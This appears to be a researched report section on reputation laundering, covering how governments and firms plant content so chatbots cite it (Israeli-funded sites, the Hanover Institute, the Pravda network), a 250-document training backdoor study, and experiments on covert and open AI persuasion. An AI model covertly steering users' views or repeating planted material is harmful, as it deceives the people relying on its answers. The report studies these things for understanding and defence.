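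Early enforcement was light. The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) sent warning letters to ten companies in December 2025. Britain's Competition and Markets Authority, acting under older law, obtained promises from Google and Amazon in 2025 to do more against fake reviews. The FTC has also retreated from pursuing the makers of AI tools. In 2024 it barred Rytr, an AI writing service, from offering a feature that turned a few words into a detailed review. It cancelled that order in December 2025, partly because it considered the order a burden on AI innovation. Businesses that post the invented reviews still violate the FTC's rule against fake reviews.

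## Changing what Wikipedia, search engines and chatbots say

Shoppers who distrust a product's star rating can read the complaints below it, but people who ask a chatbot about a company or government get a single answer, assembled from sources they may never open. Reputation launderers who get their material into that answer don't need their own readers or an editor's approval.

### Two routes into an answer

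A web page can influence a chatbot through training or through live retrieval. During training, developers feed a model enormous amounts of text and adjust its internal numbers until it predicts that text well. Much of the text comes from public archives such as Common Crawl, which releases about 2 billion pages a month. A page used in training can keep influencing the chatbot until the developers train a new model. The chatbot doesn't link to the page, so users can't check the source.

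With retrieval, the system searches the web after the user asks a question, and the model writes an answer from some of the results, usually with links. A page can appear in answers within a day of publication, and the chatbot's owner can exclude it by blocking the site.

Martinez (2026), in *Optimizing Visibility in Generative Engines*, reviewed 45 studies and split retrieval into steps. The chance that an answer cites a page is

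P(cited) = P(search) × P(found | search) × P(cited | found).

The first factor, whether the chatbot searches the web, is easy to overlook. In one set of tests, ChatGPT answered without searching 57.8% of the time. Suppose a search finds a launderer's page one time in ten, and the model cites half of the pages it finds. The page would be cited in 0.422 × 0.1 × 0.5, or about 2%, of answers. Rewriting the page so that the model always cites it when a search finds it would only double that, to about 4%.

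Obscure questions are the easiest to influence, because a planted page has little competition. Twenty planted pages make up a sixth of the total if 100 independent pages discuss a subject, but ten elevenths if only two do. In February 2026 a technology journalist posted an article on a personal website about reporters who excel at eating hot dogs, and claimed to have won a championship that never took place. About a day later ChatGPT, Google's Gemini and Google's AI search summaries repeated the claim. Schneier's *Poisoning AI Training Data* describes the episode, but the article must have reached these systems through live search rather than training, because nobody retrains a model in a day.

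The same seems to hold for training. For *Pravda in the pipeline* (2026), researchers at the Atlantic Council's Digital Forensic Research Lab gave Meta's open-weight model Llama 3.1 405B the first sentence of a 2023 article by the Russian state broadcaster RT. The model completed the article, which advanced a false story about American biological laboratories in Ukraine, almost word for word. Common Crawl had archived the article at least 17 times that year, and few outlets outside Russia had written about the subject.

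But a model won't necessarily reproduce a page just because it is in the archive. Common Crawl held nearly 10,000 pages from a website belonging to Doppelgänger, another Russian operation, and the researchers could not get the model to reproduce any of them. Meta filters its data before training, which may explain the difference. Text from the websites of a Chinese network called Glassbridge is missing from the archive because the pages load it with a script that Common Crawl's software doesn't run.

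In an October 2025 experiment by Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute, 250 planted documents were enough to give models a hidden "backdoor", a rare phrase that made them produce gibberish. The phrase appeared nowhere else in the training data. News reports often say that 250 documents can compromise a model of any size, but changing a model's account of a war is a different problem, because thousands of genuine articles contradict the planted ones.

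### Generative engine optimisation

Generative engine optimisation means designing web content so that chatbots and AI search summaries repeat or cite it. It is the successor to search engine optimisation, which is meant to move a page up a list of links. Most customers for it are ordinary companies.

The paper by Aggarwal and colleagues that gave the field its name is also the source of its most popular statistic. As Martinez recounts, the researchers took 10,000 queries and gave GPT-3.5 the top five Google results for each. They then rewrote one of the five pages in nine ways and measured how much of the answer came from it, giving more weight to words near the beginning. With no changes, the page's average share was 19.3%. Adding quotations raised the share to 27.2%, a relative gain of 41%, and adding statistics raised it to 25.2%. Stuffing the page with keywords, an old search engine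 trick, lowered it to 17.7%.

Marketers used this result to promise up to 40% more visibility. But the model in the experiment had already been given the page, so the result doesn't show that a search would have found it.

Studies that cover more of the process are much less encouraging for marketers. Kim and colleagues built a test system that had to find pages among 171,003 documents before it could cite them. Rewriting a page's main text to appeal to the model made the page about 9% less likely to reach the top 20 search results and reduced its citations by 6%. Puerto and colleagues tried 54 combinations of technique and subject area, and only three produced a significant gain. None of the three involved answering factual questions, and the gains shrank as more competitors used the same techniques.

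A page most reliably influences a chatbot's answer when it is relevant to the question and ranks high in the search results. When Wan and colleagues gave models pages that contradicted one another, the models strongly favoured the page that addressed the question most directly. Scientific references and a neutral tone, which people tend to take as signs of credibility, often mattered less. A company or government laundering its reputation therefore has good reason to use a question that readers might type as its headline.

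*Generative Engine Optimization at Scale* (2026) reports that, among 102 brands on the platform of a company that sells this kind of service, a brand's existing stature had the most influence on its initial visibility. Martinez concludes that rewriting can change how a model uses a page it has already found, but that no technique has been proven to have a lasting effect across platforms on whether the model finds the page.

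Pushing unwanted stories down the search results may also work less well than it used to. One audit in Martinez's review found that 53% of the domains cited in Google's AI summaries were missing from the top ten ordinary results, and 27% from the top hundred. Jeffrey Epstein's consultants worked to push his conviction off the first page, but an AI summary could put such a story back at the top. It could also draw on a flattering page that few people would have scrolled down to.

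### Small edits to Wikipedia

*London PR firm rewrites Wikipedia for governments and billionaires*, published by the Bureau of Investigative Journalism in January 2026, reports that the public relations firm Portland Communications paid intermediaries to edit Wikipedia for its clients. Portland used a middleman because it had already been caught editing Wikipedia. "The question was how we could keep doing it without getting caught," one former employee said. The Bureau spoke to six former employees involved in some of this work and analysed the edits.

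Qatar, one of the clients, faced criticism ahead of the 2022 football World Cup over the deaths of migrant workers who built its stadiums. The edits buried unfavourable coverage beneath material that suited the government or changed the caveats around it, and obscured mentions of a major terrorist-financing case involving Qatari businessmen. According to Air Mail's summary of the findings, other edits favoured one side in Libya's divided government and removed evidence that a billion-dollar project with funding from the Gates Foundation had failed. Portland and Qatar did not respond to the Bureau.

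On this evidence, the Qatari case meets all three tests for laundering. The criticism was on record, the edits made it less visible, and the middleman hid who was paying, although Wikipedia's terms require paid editors to disclose their client. Portland's founder, Tim Allan, resigned in February 2026 as communications chief to Keir Starmer, then Britain's prime minister. Air Mail attributes the embarrassment to the allegations against the firm.

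The edits lasted because they were small. Volunteers watch for changes and can undo them with a click. Someone who deletes a whole section on human rights will probably attract their attention, but moving a paragraph down the page leaves every sentence and footnote intact. Alberto Fittarelli, a researcher at the University of Toronto's Citizen Lab, said in the lab's *London PR Firm Rewrites Wikipedia for Governments and Billionaires* (2026) that such edits are convincing "precisely because they are hardly noticeable". The Bureau has since pointed out that publishing outright misinformation on Wikipedia is hard, which may be why launderers settle for changing the order and emphasis.

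Companies and governments don't need AI to edit Wikipedia, but their edits can affect AI answers, because developers have trained models on Wikipedia for years and chatbots often retrieve its articles. A model that condenses a long article into one paragraph probably keeps the beginning and drops much of the rest, so criticism that an editor has moved to the bottom may not appear in the answer. Tracing a particular answer to a particular edit would be difficult, because the model writes the answer in its own words.

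### The Clock Tower X contract

Unlike Wikipedia edits, which are cheap and secret, Israel's attempt to influence chatbots is expensive and partly public because of the Foreign Agents Registration Act (FARA). This 1938 American law requires people who do political or public relations work for a foreign government to register with the Justice Department, submit their contracts, file copies of the material they distribute and label that material with the client's name. Anyone can read the filings online.

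Clock Tower X, a firm owned by Donald Trump's 2020 campaign manager Brad Parscale, registered in September 2025. It works for the Israeli government through Havas Media Germany, part of the French advertising group Havas. Sludge's *Israel's New U.S. Influence Campaigns Target TikTok, Churches and ChatGPT* (2025) put the first contract at $6 million until the end of that year. The stated aim was to combat antisemitism in the United States. Responsible Statecraft, the magazine of the Quincy Institute, a think tank that favours military restraint, reported that at least 80% of the content was for young audiences on platforms such as TikTok. The contract also provided for the "deployment of websites and content to deliver GPT framing results on GPT conversations".

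By July 2026 the contract had grown to a reported $46.5 million, which covers advertising and social media as well as efforts to change chatbots' answers. The Guardian's *Fake US thinktank set up and funded by Israel sought to game* (2026) reports smaller recorded payments, totalling $15 million in six instalments between October 2025 and March 2026.

Market Brew, a search-modelling company in which Parscale's firm invests, helped with the design. The team built an imitation AI platform and tested which pages it would pick up, according to Axios' *Trump alum helps Israel mount AI influence campaign* (2026). Pages with solid sources, a factual tone and a tight structure did best. The Washington Examiner's *Israel funds front websites in attempt to push ChatGPT into promoting pro-war* reported at least 11 websites, each with its own name and theme. Allyvia promotes the American-Israeli alliance,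 for example, and Fact Signal presents itself as a fact-checker.

Most of these sites get only a few hundred visitors a month, according to Drop Site News' *Israel Is Paying Millions to Train AI Chatbots How to Talk About*. One article casts doubt on the killing of Hind Rajab, a five-year-old Palestinian girl who died in Gaza in 2024, and another claims that most journalists in Gaza had ties to terrorist organisations. When Drop Site asked Perplexity, an AI search engine, whether closer military cooperation with Israel would benefit the United States, it answered "Yes" and listed Allyvia as its top source. Microsoft's Copilot also cited the network.

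### The Hanover Institute

In August 2026 Politico reported on a second Havas contractor, the New York media company Piro. Piro had created the Hanover Institute for Public Policy, which, like the Burke Institute, looked like a think tank. The Guardian found no sign that the institute exists as a legal entity anywhere. Its site lists no researchers.

The institute published 124 reports between 6 and 14 August, totalling more than 560,000 words, which would take a person writing 1,000 words a day a year and a half. 404 Media ran three of them through the detection tool Pangram for *Israel Is Running a Synthetic Think Tank to Influence AI Search Results*, and Pangram classified everything except the bibliographies as AI-written. Responsible Statecraft tested 12 with GPTZero for *Israel creates fake think tank in likely attempt to dupe AI chatbots* (2026), and GPTZero flagged 11 with high confidence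 and one with moderate confidence. Detectors make mistakes, but the institute also published 73 of the reports in two days, which leaves little doubt that it used AI to write them.

All but one of the headlines open with a question, such as "Is Israel Carrying Out a Genocide in Gaza?" The reports cite United Nations agencies, the World Bank and Amnesty International, and some contain statistics of their own. The Hanover Institute's *How Gaza-War Headlines Name the Agent of Violence* (2026), for instance, classifies 1,976 news headlines. Relevance to a likely question, references and extractable numbers have each helped pages in at least some of the optimisation experiments.

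The reports seldom deny anything outright. The Guardian counted 20 that answer accusations of genocide or apartheid by noting that no court has given a verdict, and 55 that attribute casualty or aid figures, including Israel's own, to "a party to the events". A 2022 study of antisemitic Facebook comments in Europe appears 454 times across 88 reports, including one on land registration. Some reports contradict the Israeli government. One describes the theory that foreign funding of universities causes antisemitic incidents, which Prime Minister Benjamin Netanyahu has promoted, as "weak and full of exceptions".

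Piro's contract doesn't mention chatbots, but there are strong reasons to infer that the work was meant to influence their answers. The company sells a service called AI Story Optimization. The founder of Res, a firm that helps clients get cited by chatbots, registered as Piro's subcontractor. The institute's site initially included a standard Res file that tells AI systems how to read a site. Daniel Rosenberg, Piro's co-founder, said Israel had hired the company to publish accurate, sourced facts and counter misinformation.

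### What happens to the label

Both contractors obeyed the labelling rule. A page that Clock Tower X (2026) filed in February names the firm as distributor, acting "on behalf of the State of Israel". Hanover's pages carry a similar line at the bottom. Parscale told the Washington Examiner that reporters hadn't uncovered anything, because the firm had disclosed it all.

Chatbot users see the label on a site only if the chatbot mentions it. Drop Site asked five chatbots for the latest news from Paxpoint, one of Parscale's sites. Claude, ChatGPT and Gemini mentioned the Israeli sponsor, but Perplexity and Copilot did not. The test covered only one site and named it in the question, which gave the chatbots more reason to describe the source than an ordinary question about Gaza would.

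Retrieval systems often give the model only the passages that match the question, so they may leave out a disclosure label at the foot of the page. The label is even less likely to survive training, because a model can learn a claim without learning where it came from. FARA requires the agent who distributes the material to label it, but does not require a chatbot's owner to repeat the label. When Nick Cleveland-Stout, a Quincy Institute researcher who has written about Hanover, raised this with Perplexity, he was told that users could visit the site and judge its trustworthiness for themselves.

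### Advocacy or laundering?

This can be defended as ordinary advocacy partly because the contracts are filed with the Justice Department, which covert operators don't do. Governments have always published their side of a dispute, and companies use the same optimisation services to sell shoes. Scott Stouffer, Market Brew's founder, told Axios that nobody can persuade an AI system directly, and that a publisher can only make its facts "eligible to be part of" the conversation. Israel's foreign ministry denies conducting influence operations in the United States.

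Critics reply that the sites present themselves as independent when they aren't. Craig Holman, who follows lobbying for the consumer group Public Citizen, called the wider Israeli effort "anything but normal lobbying activity" and said he had never heard of another lobbying interest manipulating search results. Alice Lee of NewsGuard, a company that rates news sites, described Hanover as a "perfect mimicry" of a credible American think tank. The institute defends keeping its authors unnamed by saying that findings should be judged by their sources and that the subject attracts harassment, but this doesn't explain why it needed to call itself an institute.

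Hanover also misdescribed its funding. It first claimed on its site that it operated without outside money, and later that this claim "was true when it was written". But Piro's filings include invoices from April and June 2026, before the reports went online in August.

FARA filings also reveal less than Parscale suggests. Until October 2025, an American subsidiary of Havas had to itemise the money it received for the Israeli account. The Guardian found that once the German company paid American contractors directly, Havas no longer had to disclose anything, because the law does not require filings from the foreign client. Readers must piece the campaign together from the filings of five firms.

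Human rights organisations and, in September 2025, a United Nations commission of inquiry have concluded that Israel committed genocide in Gaza. Israel rejects this conclusion. Hanover's reports stress the absence of a court verdict, but that doesn't erase the evidence. Whether the campaign hides its sponsor depends on how people encounter it. The few hundred people a month who visit a Clock Tower site see it labelled as advocacy. But the firm wrote the sites for people who would read the content in a chatbot's answer, and if they don't see the label there, the effect is the same as laundering.

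### How often chatbots repeat planted material

Parscale's team told Axios that popular AI systems were using its content but provided no data. Journalists ran their own tests, with contradictory results.

| Who tested | Planted source | Chatbots that cited it | Chatbots that did not |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drop Site News | Clock Tower X sites | Perplexity, Copilot | – |
| Washington Examiner | Clock Tower X sites | None | ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude |
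| Axios | Clock Tower X sites | None | ChatGPT |
| Politico | Hanover Institute | ChatGPT, Perplexity | – |
| Novara Media | Hanover Institute | None | ChatGPT, Claude, Perplexity |

The Politico result comes from Politis' *Politico Probe Examines Israeli Effort to Shape AI Responses on Gaza*, and the last row comes from Novara Media's *Israel Is Trying to Game ChatGPT Results About Gaza and the IDF*.

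The positive and negative results can both be right, because a chatbot may cite different sources when it is asked the same question again. Martinez describes a 45-day audit of four AI search systems in which the sources for a given question on two different days typically overlapped by only 34 to 42%, counting shared sources as a share of all sources used on either day. If a chatbot cites a site in one answer out of ten, someone who asks seven times still has a 48% chance of never seeing it. The positive tests therefore show that chatbots can cite the sites, and the negative ones suggest that they don't always do so. No published test has repeated enough questions to measure how often they do.

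A chatbot's citation of this material does not prove that the model was trained on it. The July 2026 release of Common Crawl contained 294 captures of Clock Tower's sites. If that release was about the usual size, that is one page in seven million, and the Israeli-Palestinian conflict is among the most heavily covered subjects in the world. Cleveland-Stout worries more about training than retrieval, because users could not check the sources, but so far there is better evidence that the material reaches chatbots through retrieval.

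The longest-running dispute concerns the Pravda network, a group of pro-Russian websites that published more than 3.6 million articles in 2024. Hardly anyone reads them, and many researchers believe that they exist to influence AI models. *TildeOpen LLM* (2026) cites the best-known evidence, a 2025 NewsGuard audit in which ten leading chatbots repeated the network's false claims in about a third of their answers. NewsGuard asked each chatbot about 15 of these claims in three ways: neutrally, with a leading question, and while posing as someone who wanted to spread the claim. Of the 450 answers, 56 (12%) linked to the network's articles.

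Later that year, however, Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues reported in the Harvard Kennedy School's *Misinformation Review* that they had found little evidence that Russia had successfully manipulated the models. Of the 416 answers they collected from four chatbots, about 5% repeated disinformation and 8% referred to the network. They attributed those references to gaps in reliable coverage.

Differences in the questions probably explain much of the gap between a third and 5%. NewsGuard chose claims that the network was known to push, and in a third of its prompts it posed as someone who wanted the false claim. Chatbots may also have picked up some of the claims from Russian state media or social networks. The two teams' figures for references to the network, 12% and 8%, are much closer. Both audits are more than a year old, and chatbots have changed a good deal since.

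Manipulation and gaps in coverage can work together, since a propagandist can look for a gap and fill it, but they call for different remedies. If the network itself is the problem, developers can block it, as TildeOpen's developers did by removing its domains from their training data. If gaps are the problem, chatbots need better sources, but many publishers won't supply them, while state media are usually free. A March 2026 memo by the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a Washington think tank, cites a finding that 71% of major news sites block AI systems from retrieving their articles (FDD, 2026).

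News coverage of the Hanover Institute inadvertently changed ChatGPT's answers about it. When the Guardian later asked for the institute's new research, ChatGPT's answer linked to four of the reports but included a warning of "significant controversy over who funds it and why it exists". A user who asked about starvation in Gaza, without naming the institute, might not have got that warning.

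## What the messages do to audiences

When a chatbot repeats a planted report, the sponsor has reached a reader but may not have changed the reader's mind. Favourable messages can protect a company or government with a record of wrongdoing in four ways, and researchers need a different kind of study to detect each.

| What happens | What researchers have to measure |
|---|---|
| People never meet the evidence | What appears in news coverage, search results and feeds |
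| People meet the evidence but doubt it | Belief in the accusation and trust in the accusers, usually in a survey experiment |
| People believe the evidence but judge the actor more kindly | Ratings of the actor by people who know what it did |
| An official acts on a false impression of public opinion | What officials decide with and without the messages |

Small effects at several of these points can add up. Suppose 40% of a company's customers hear about a scandal, half of them believe it, and a third of the believers stop buying. The company loses 6.7% of its customers. If a campaign cuts each of the three shares by a fifth, the company loses 3.4%, or about half as many. An experiment that tells every participant about the scandal would miss the campaign's effect on how many people hear about it.

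Researchers have to analyse coverage to find out what people never see. Carter (2024) analysed American newspapers whose journalists went on trips sponsored by the Chinese government. Afterwards, those newspapers portrayed China as less of a threat and shifted their focus from its human rights violations to its openness to economic cooperation. Newspapers that accept such trips may differ from those that refuse. The analysis also covers only articles, so it doesn't show what readers came to think.

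### Propaganda articles

Most experiments show people a message and then ask what they believe. Goldstein, Chao and colleagues did this in December 2021 for *How persuasive is AI-generated propaganda?* (2024), using GPT-3, which OpenAI has long since replaced. They started with six short articles from covert campaigns that probably had Iranian or Russian state backing. For each topic, they gave GPT-3 a sentence or two stating the article's main point and three unrelated propaganda articles as style examples, then had it write three new versions.

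The 8,221 American participants each read articles on two of the topics and rated the main claims of all six. Among people who had read nothing on a topic, 24.4% agreed with the claim, compared with 47.4% of those who read the original propaganda and 43.5% of those who read a GPT-3 article. Two of the 18 GPT-3 articles did not make the intended point. Without those two, agreement among GPT-3 readers was 45.6%, which was statistically indistinguishable from agreement among readers of the original propaganda.

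With a better-written prompt and only the best of three articles on each topic, the score reached 52.7%. That figure probably overstates how well the method works, because the researchers picked the best articles using the same survey answers that they then averaged. Some of those articles will have scored well by chance, and a propagandist would have to guess in advance which article would work.

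Many of the claims were probably new to most Americans, such as the claim that Saudi Arabia had promised to help pay for the border wall with Mexico. Participants answered right after reading, so the experiment doesn't show how long the effect lasted. Only 38.7% of readers found the original propaganda trustworthy, yet it almost doubled agreement with its claims. People can apparently accept a claim from a source they doubt. In the real DC Weekly campaign, Wack and colleagues found no significant loss of persuasiveness when the operators switched to an AI model.

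### Conversations

A chatbot can answer objections, which an article cannot. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments with 18,978 text conversations. In three of the experiments, British participants rated a policy proposal from 0 to 100, chatted with a person or an AI model that argued for it, and rated it again. A control group chatted about something non-political.

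| Persuader | Gain in agreement over the control group (points) |
|---|---|
| Randomly recruited laypeople | 4.7 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 |
| Top performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 |
| Elite competitive debaters | 8.3 |
| The same debaters after coaching | 9.7 |
| AI models | about 13 |

The debaters, who included four world champions, chose the topics and spent about eight paid hours on research. Prizes of up to £1,000 gave them good reason to try hard. For the coaching, they practised against the AI that had beaten them and could see what it would have said at any point in their own conversations.

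The models seem to have won by writing more. A typical AI reply ran to 294 words and arrived in under a second, while a debater took about a minute and a half to write 54. When the researchers slowed the AI down and shortened its messages to match, it did no better than the coached debaters. It also made fewer checkable claims, about 12 per conversation instead of 37, and across all the groups the number of claims closely predicted persuasiveness. Accurate claims persuaded no better than inaccurate ones, and participants hardly noticed the difference. This helps anyone defending a bad record, because their best arguments may be false.

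In the fourth experiment, participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. An AI model increased the average donation by about 21 pence over the control group. Canvassers from a firm that had raised money for that charity increased it by about 7 pence.

Five to ten months later, the AI's effect on opinions had dropped from 12.9 points to 1.9 among the people who answered again, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. After about four and a half months, neither the AI nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on a new decision to donate.

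### Persuasion that has to wait for an opening

These participants had agreed to spend a median of 14 minutes discussing politics. In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) tested what happens when people use a chatbot for their own purposes. They built a chatbot and paid registered voters in California, Florida and South Dakota to use it. After four weeks of ordinary use, they randomly divided 3,160 of them into three groups. In one group, the chatbot argued for eight weeks against each person's view of universal basic income, a regular payment to everybody, whenever the subject fitted the conversation. The other two groups used an unmodified chatbot, and one of them had a single openly persuasive conversation at the end.

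Eight weeks of covert argument by a chatbot moved opinion by 0.034 standard deviations, while a single open conversation moved it by 0.36. A standard deviation is roughly how far a typical answer lies from the average. When the researchers treated a question about paying everyone $1,500 a month as a ballot, the covert chatbot gained 1 percentage point and the open conversation gained 21. The uncertainty range for the covert chatbot runs from a loss of 1.6 points to a gain of 3.7, so its true effect could be zero.

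One reason is that many people never heard the arguments. Velez and colleagues chose basic income because it connects to everyday topics such as jobs and money, but after five weeks the chatbot had mentioned it to only a third of the group. They then added an economic news story and suggested conversation topics to the platform, and 40% still never heard about it. Even among people who did hear the chatbot argue its side, the estimated effect was only 0.068. Participants whose usual conversations gave the chatbot many openings to bring it up heard more than twice as many arguments as those whose conversations gave it few, but their views didn't change more as a result.

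The ten-to-one ratio also depends on timing. The researchers measured the open conversation's effect immediately, while many of the covert remarks were weeks old. If its effect faded as much as that of the AI's arguments in Hackenburg and colleagues' experiments, about 0.05 standard deviations would remain some months later. The covert effect would presumably shrink as well.

### What carries over to reputation

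A short post differs from a 14-minute chat mainly in how much it can include. A post has room for one or two claims and doesn't answer objections, while the AI models in Hackenburg and colleagues' experiments made about 37 claims per conversation. The covert chatbot was closer to a post. It wrote a median of 54 words about basic income per conversation, about the length of a full tweet, compared with 212 in the open conversation. Its tiny effect is probably a better guide to a single post's effect than the 13 or 21 points from long conversations.

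Persuasion also depends on the subject. Participants in these experiments were weighing a policy, on which reasonable people disagree. Someone who knows that a company hid a safety defect knows a fact, and praise for the company's scholarships doesn't contradict it. Hackenburg and colleagues' AI won over 48% of the people who had initially opposed its position, but those people were giving up an opinion, which is easier than giving up a fact. A launderer's praise also raises the question of who is paying for it, which a policy argument from a stranger may not.

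Planted material in chatbots may work better than covert remarks, because users who ask about a company's safety record don't need to be steered towards the subject. Velez and colleagues suggest that biased sources could have larger effects than those they observed. But a chatbot that repeats a flattering page usually isn't set up to persuade anyone, and it may also cite critical pages. None of these experiments measured that situation.

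### Good deeds by companies with bad reputations

Consumer researchers have tested praise of discredited companies more directly. For *The Effect of Corporate Social Responsibility Activities on Companies With Bad Reputations*, Yoon, Gürhan-Canli and Schwarz (2006) invented a Belgian cigarette maker called Zenet. In the first of three experiments, 128 American students read about the company. A control group learned nothing more. The others also read that Zenet supported either cancer research or environmental protection, and were told that this information came from either Zenet's own advertising or an independent rating organisation.

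Good works improved Zenet's image only when participants thought its motives were sincere. They had no effect when the motives were unclear, and when the motives seemed insincere, participants thought worse of Zenet than if they had never heard about its good works. Participants were especially suspicious when a company whose products cause cancer supported cancer research, and more so when they learned of the support from the company itself. A company could avoid the damage by spending more on the cause than on advertising its support.

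If the same news helps a sponsor more when it comes from an independent organisation, as these results suggest, a sponsor has a reason to pay for a fake one. However, the students judged a fictional company in an unpopular industry and had not read about any particular offence.

*Is reactive corporate social responsibility such a bad idea?* (Baghi and Antonetti, 2026) did present a specific crisis. Its three experiments, which used invented and real brands, compared a plain apology with a social project meant to make amends. The project worked better than the apology only for brands that people already associated with social responsibility. For brands known for performance, it did no better than an apology, which costs much less. The paper's review of earlier experiments is consistent with Zenet. It found that consumers are less sceptical of such projects when they hear about them from outside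 the company, and less forgiving when the company could have prevented the harm.

Ulke and Schons, however, propose in *CSR as a Selling of Indulgences* that companies with bad reputations gain more from good works than well-regarded ones, because the contrast with what people expect is greater. This is compatible with the Zenet result if a bad reputation both leaves more room for improvement and makes people quicker to suspect a motive. The net effect would then depend on how well the company hides its self-interest.

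*Effects of green messages in advertisements*, a meta-analysis of earlier experiments, reports that green messages of all kinds, including honest ones, have significant effects on people's attitudes to the advertisements. An experiment published in 2025 and described by the University of Cambridge used an ExxonMobil advertisement about renewable energy that was made to resemble a news article. Labelling it helped participants recognise it as advertising, but didn't help them see that the material was biased and misleading. The researchers found that warning people about such tactics beforehand could help them see this.

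### Sportswashing

Experiments on sportswashing test whether a government gains from openly hosting an event. In *The limits of sportswashing*, Gerschewski, Giebler and colleagues (2024) surveyed about 14,000 people in eight European countries in the weeks before the 2022 World Cup in Qatar. Each person read one of three short texts, which either gave neutral facts about the tournament, stressed Qatar's efficient and sustainable organisation, or stressed its human rights record.

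The efficiency text improved people's views of Qatar as a host, and the human rights text worsened them. The gap between the two was almost three quarters of a point on a seven-point scale, or about 0.6 standard deviations, and the human rights text accounted for more of it. If that holds outside the survey, a government gains more by hiding criticism than by adding praise, which gives it a reason to use flooding.

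Participants rated whether giving Qatar the tournament was reasonable, whether it would be well organised and whether Qatar's reputation would improve. A weakness of this measure is that someone who had just read about good organisation might agree with the second statement without thinking any better of the government. Opinion also differed between countries before participants had read anything. Around 90% of respondents in Germany and Sweden thought badly of Qatar's human rights record, while opinion in Romania was evenly split, so a campaign with no chance in Sweden might have some success in Romania.

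The Journal of Politics Blog's *What do dictatorships get from hosting sports events?* reports a survey of more than 2,000 Germans. Christian Gläßel, Adam Scharpf and Pearce Edwards conducted it just before and just after the tournament's opening ceremony, before Germany had played. Opinions of Qatar's treatment of workers and gay people, its influence and its organisational skill did not change. Only opinions of the situation of women improved.

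Qatar's image barely improved, but respondents became warmer towards the Arab world as a whole and more critical of how German media had covered Qatar. They also trusted German media less in general, and more of them opposed boycotts of autocratic hosts. On X, most people had been criticising Qatar and football's governing body before the ceremony, but afterwards almost all the comments were complaints about hypocritical reporting. This loss of trust could help Qatar, because readers might doubt the next newspaper report on its workers.

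The researchers compared people over a few days and did not randomly assign anyone to watch the ceremony, so other events in those days could have contributed to the changes. They also asked many questions, so a single change, such as the one about women, could be due to chance.

### What governments get from publicists

Dukalskis, Gläßel and Scharpf collected more than 7,000 documents on contracts between dictatorships and American public relations and lobbying firms from 1945 to 2022 (*PR firms are working for brutal regimes, and getting away with it*). Dictatorships were more likely to hire a firm when they became more repressive and before hosting a big event.

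This timing makes the effect hard to measure. Governments hire publicists when they have the most to hide, so those that spend the most will often have the worst press, even if the publicists help. A researcher would need to compare similarly repressive governments that received a similar amount of news coverage, only some of which had hired a firm.

Some campaigns have succeeded and others have failed. Publicists for Syria's ruling Assad family presented it as modern and stable, and their work led to an admiring *Vogue* profile of Bashar al-Assad's wife in early 2011, shortly before the government began crushing mass protests. One of the publicists was surprised that journalists had printed the propaganda. Russia and its state gas company paid the agency Ketchum more than $40 million between 2010 and 2014, according to the Center for Public Integrity's *U.S. lobbying, PR firms give human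 rights abusers a friendly face*. President Vladimir Putin's spokesman, who had an interest in blaming the audience, said the contract had ended because such work could not succeed amid "anti-Russian hysteria". Russia had annexed Crimea in 2014, and publicity probably could not have outweighed that.

### When people see the motive

The backlash in the Zenet experiment arose because participants could guess the motive. Velez and colleagues found a milder backlash when the motive was supposed to stay hidden. People whose chatbot had argued covertly were slightly more likely than the control group to rate it as biased and as trying to persuade them, and slightly less willing to recommend it or keep using it. The differences were about 0.12 standard deviations, and both groups trusted and used the chatbot equally. An AI company could lose customers this way, but a launderer who plants a page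 in someone else's chatbot has no such customers to lose.

Learning that a machine wrote a message seems to matter much less to audiences than learning who paid for it. Hackenburg and colleagues cite research in which labelling messages as AI-generated did not make them less persuasive. So exposing a campaign's use of AI may harm it less than exposing who paid and what the client wanted to hide. Even exposing the client helps only if the people who saw the campaign find out, and they are often not the people who read investigations.

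The German survey suggests that the backlash can also hit critics. When an accuser seems one-sided, the audience has a reason to doubt the evidence, even if the accused has said nothing.

### Likes and impressions

Covert campaigns can influence readers who never react in public. Platforms and AI companies often judge these campaigns by likes, shares and replies, and people then wrongly take low numbers as proof of failure. The people whose chatbot covertly argued with them sent about as many messages as everyone else, and only a survey revealed the effect. Filler posts can push a report down a feed without getting a single like, as in Rwanda's case. The emails about gas heaters in Los Angeles went to officials' inboxes, so there were no likes to count.

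Low views are better evidence than low engagement that a campaign had little effect, because a post that 50 people see can directly change at most 50 minds. A post can influence more people if a journalist, an official or a chatbot repeats it.

The opposite mistake is to treat impressions as proof of success. Suppose a campaign gets a million impressions, each person sees five of its posts, and one person in ten reads them attentively. That leaves 20,000 readers. If the posts worked as well as the GPT-3 articles that Goldstein and colleagues tested, about 3,800 of those readers would come to agree with the claim. If the effect faded as much as the effect of the AI conversations did, fewer than 600 of them would still agree months later. The reading rates are guesses, and short posts probably persuade less than articles, so the number could be far lower.

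Reach still matters because, as Hackenburg and colleagues point out about mass persuasion, the number of people who see a message varies much more than how persuasive it is. A dull post with ten million readers can have more effect than a brilliant one with a thousand. But the effect of a campaign meant to hide evidence depends on how many people saw the evidence compared with how many would have seen it otherwise. The campaign's own impression count doesn't measure this difference.

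Officials are the hardest audience to study. A forged letter can influence an official who doesn't accept its argument, because the official only has to believe that a constituent sent it. Goldstein and colleagues mention research on whether elected officials reply to AI-written letters, but a reply shows little more than that the letter passed as genuine. To measure the effect on votes, a researcher would have to send invented letters to some officials and not to others before a real decision, which would mislead the recipients about what their constituents want.

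## Checking a company's claims against its record

Audiences can discount a company's good deeds only if they know about its bad ones, and laundering works by hiding the bad ones. Software could reveal some of them by comparing what a company publishes with what it has done. Researchers have developed this idea most for greenwashing, because large companies publish long environmental reports and emissions and fines are recorded as numbers.

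### From a sentence to a verdict

Suppose a company writes, "We cut carbon emissions from our factories by 30% in 2025." An automated check takes four steps.

1. A classifier, meaning a model that sorts text into categories, picks out the sentences that make an environmental claim. A long report contains many others, about sales or staffing.
2. Another classifier sorts the claims by how specific they are, and by whether they describe something the company has done or something it intends to do. The sentence about factories is specific and describes a completed action. "We are committed to a greener future" is vague and describes an intention at most.
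3. A search program retrieves evidence. Here it needs the factories' emissions for 2024 and 2025, preferably from a regulator, along with any fines and news reports.
4. A language model decides whether the evidence supports the claim, contradicts it or is missing.

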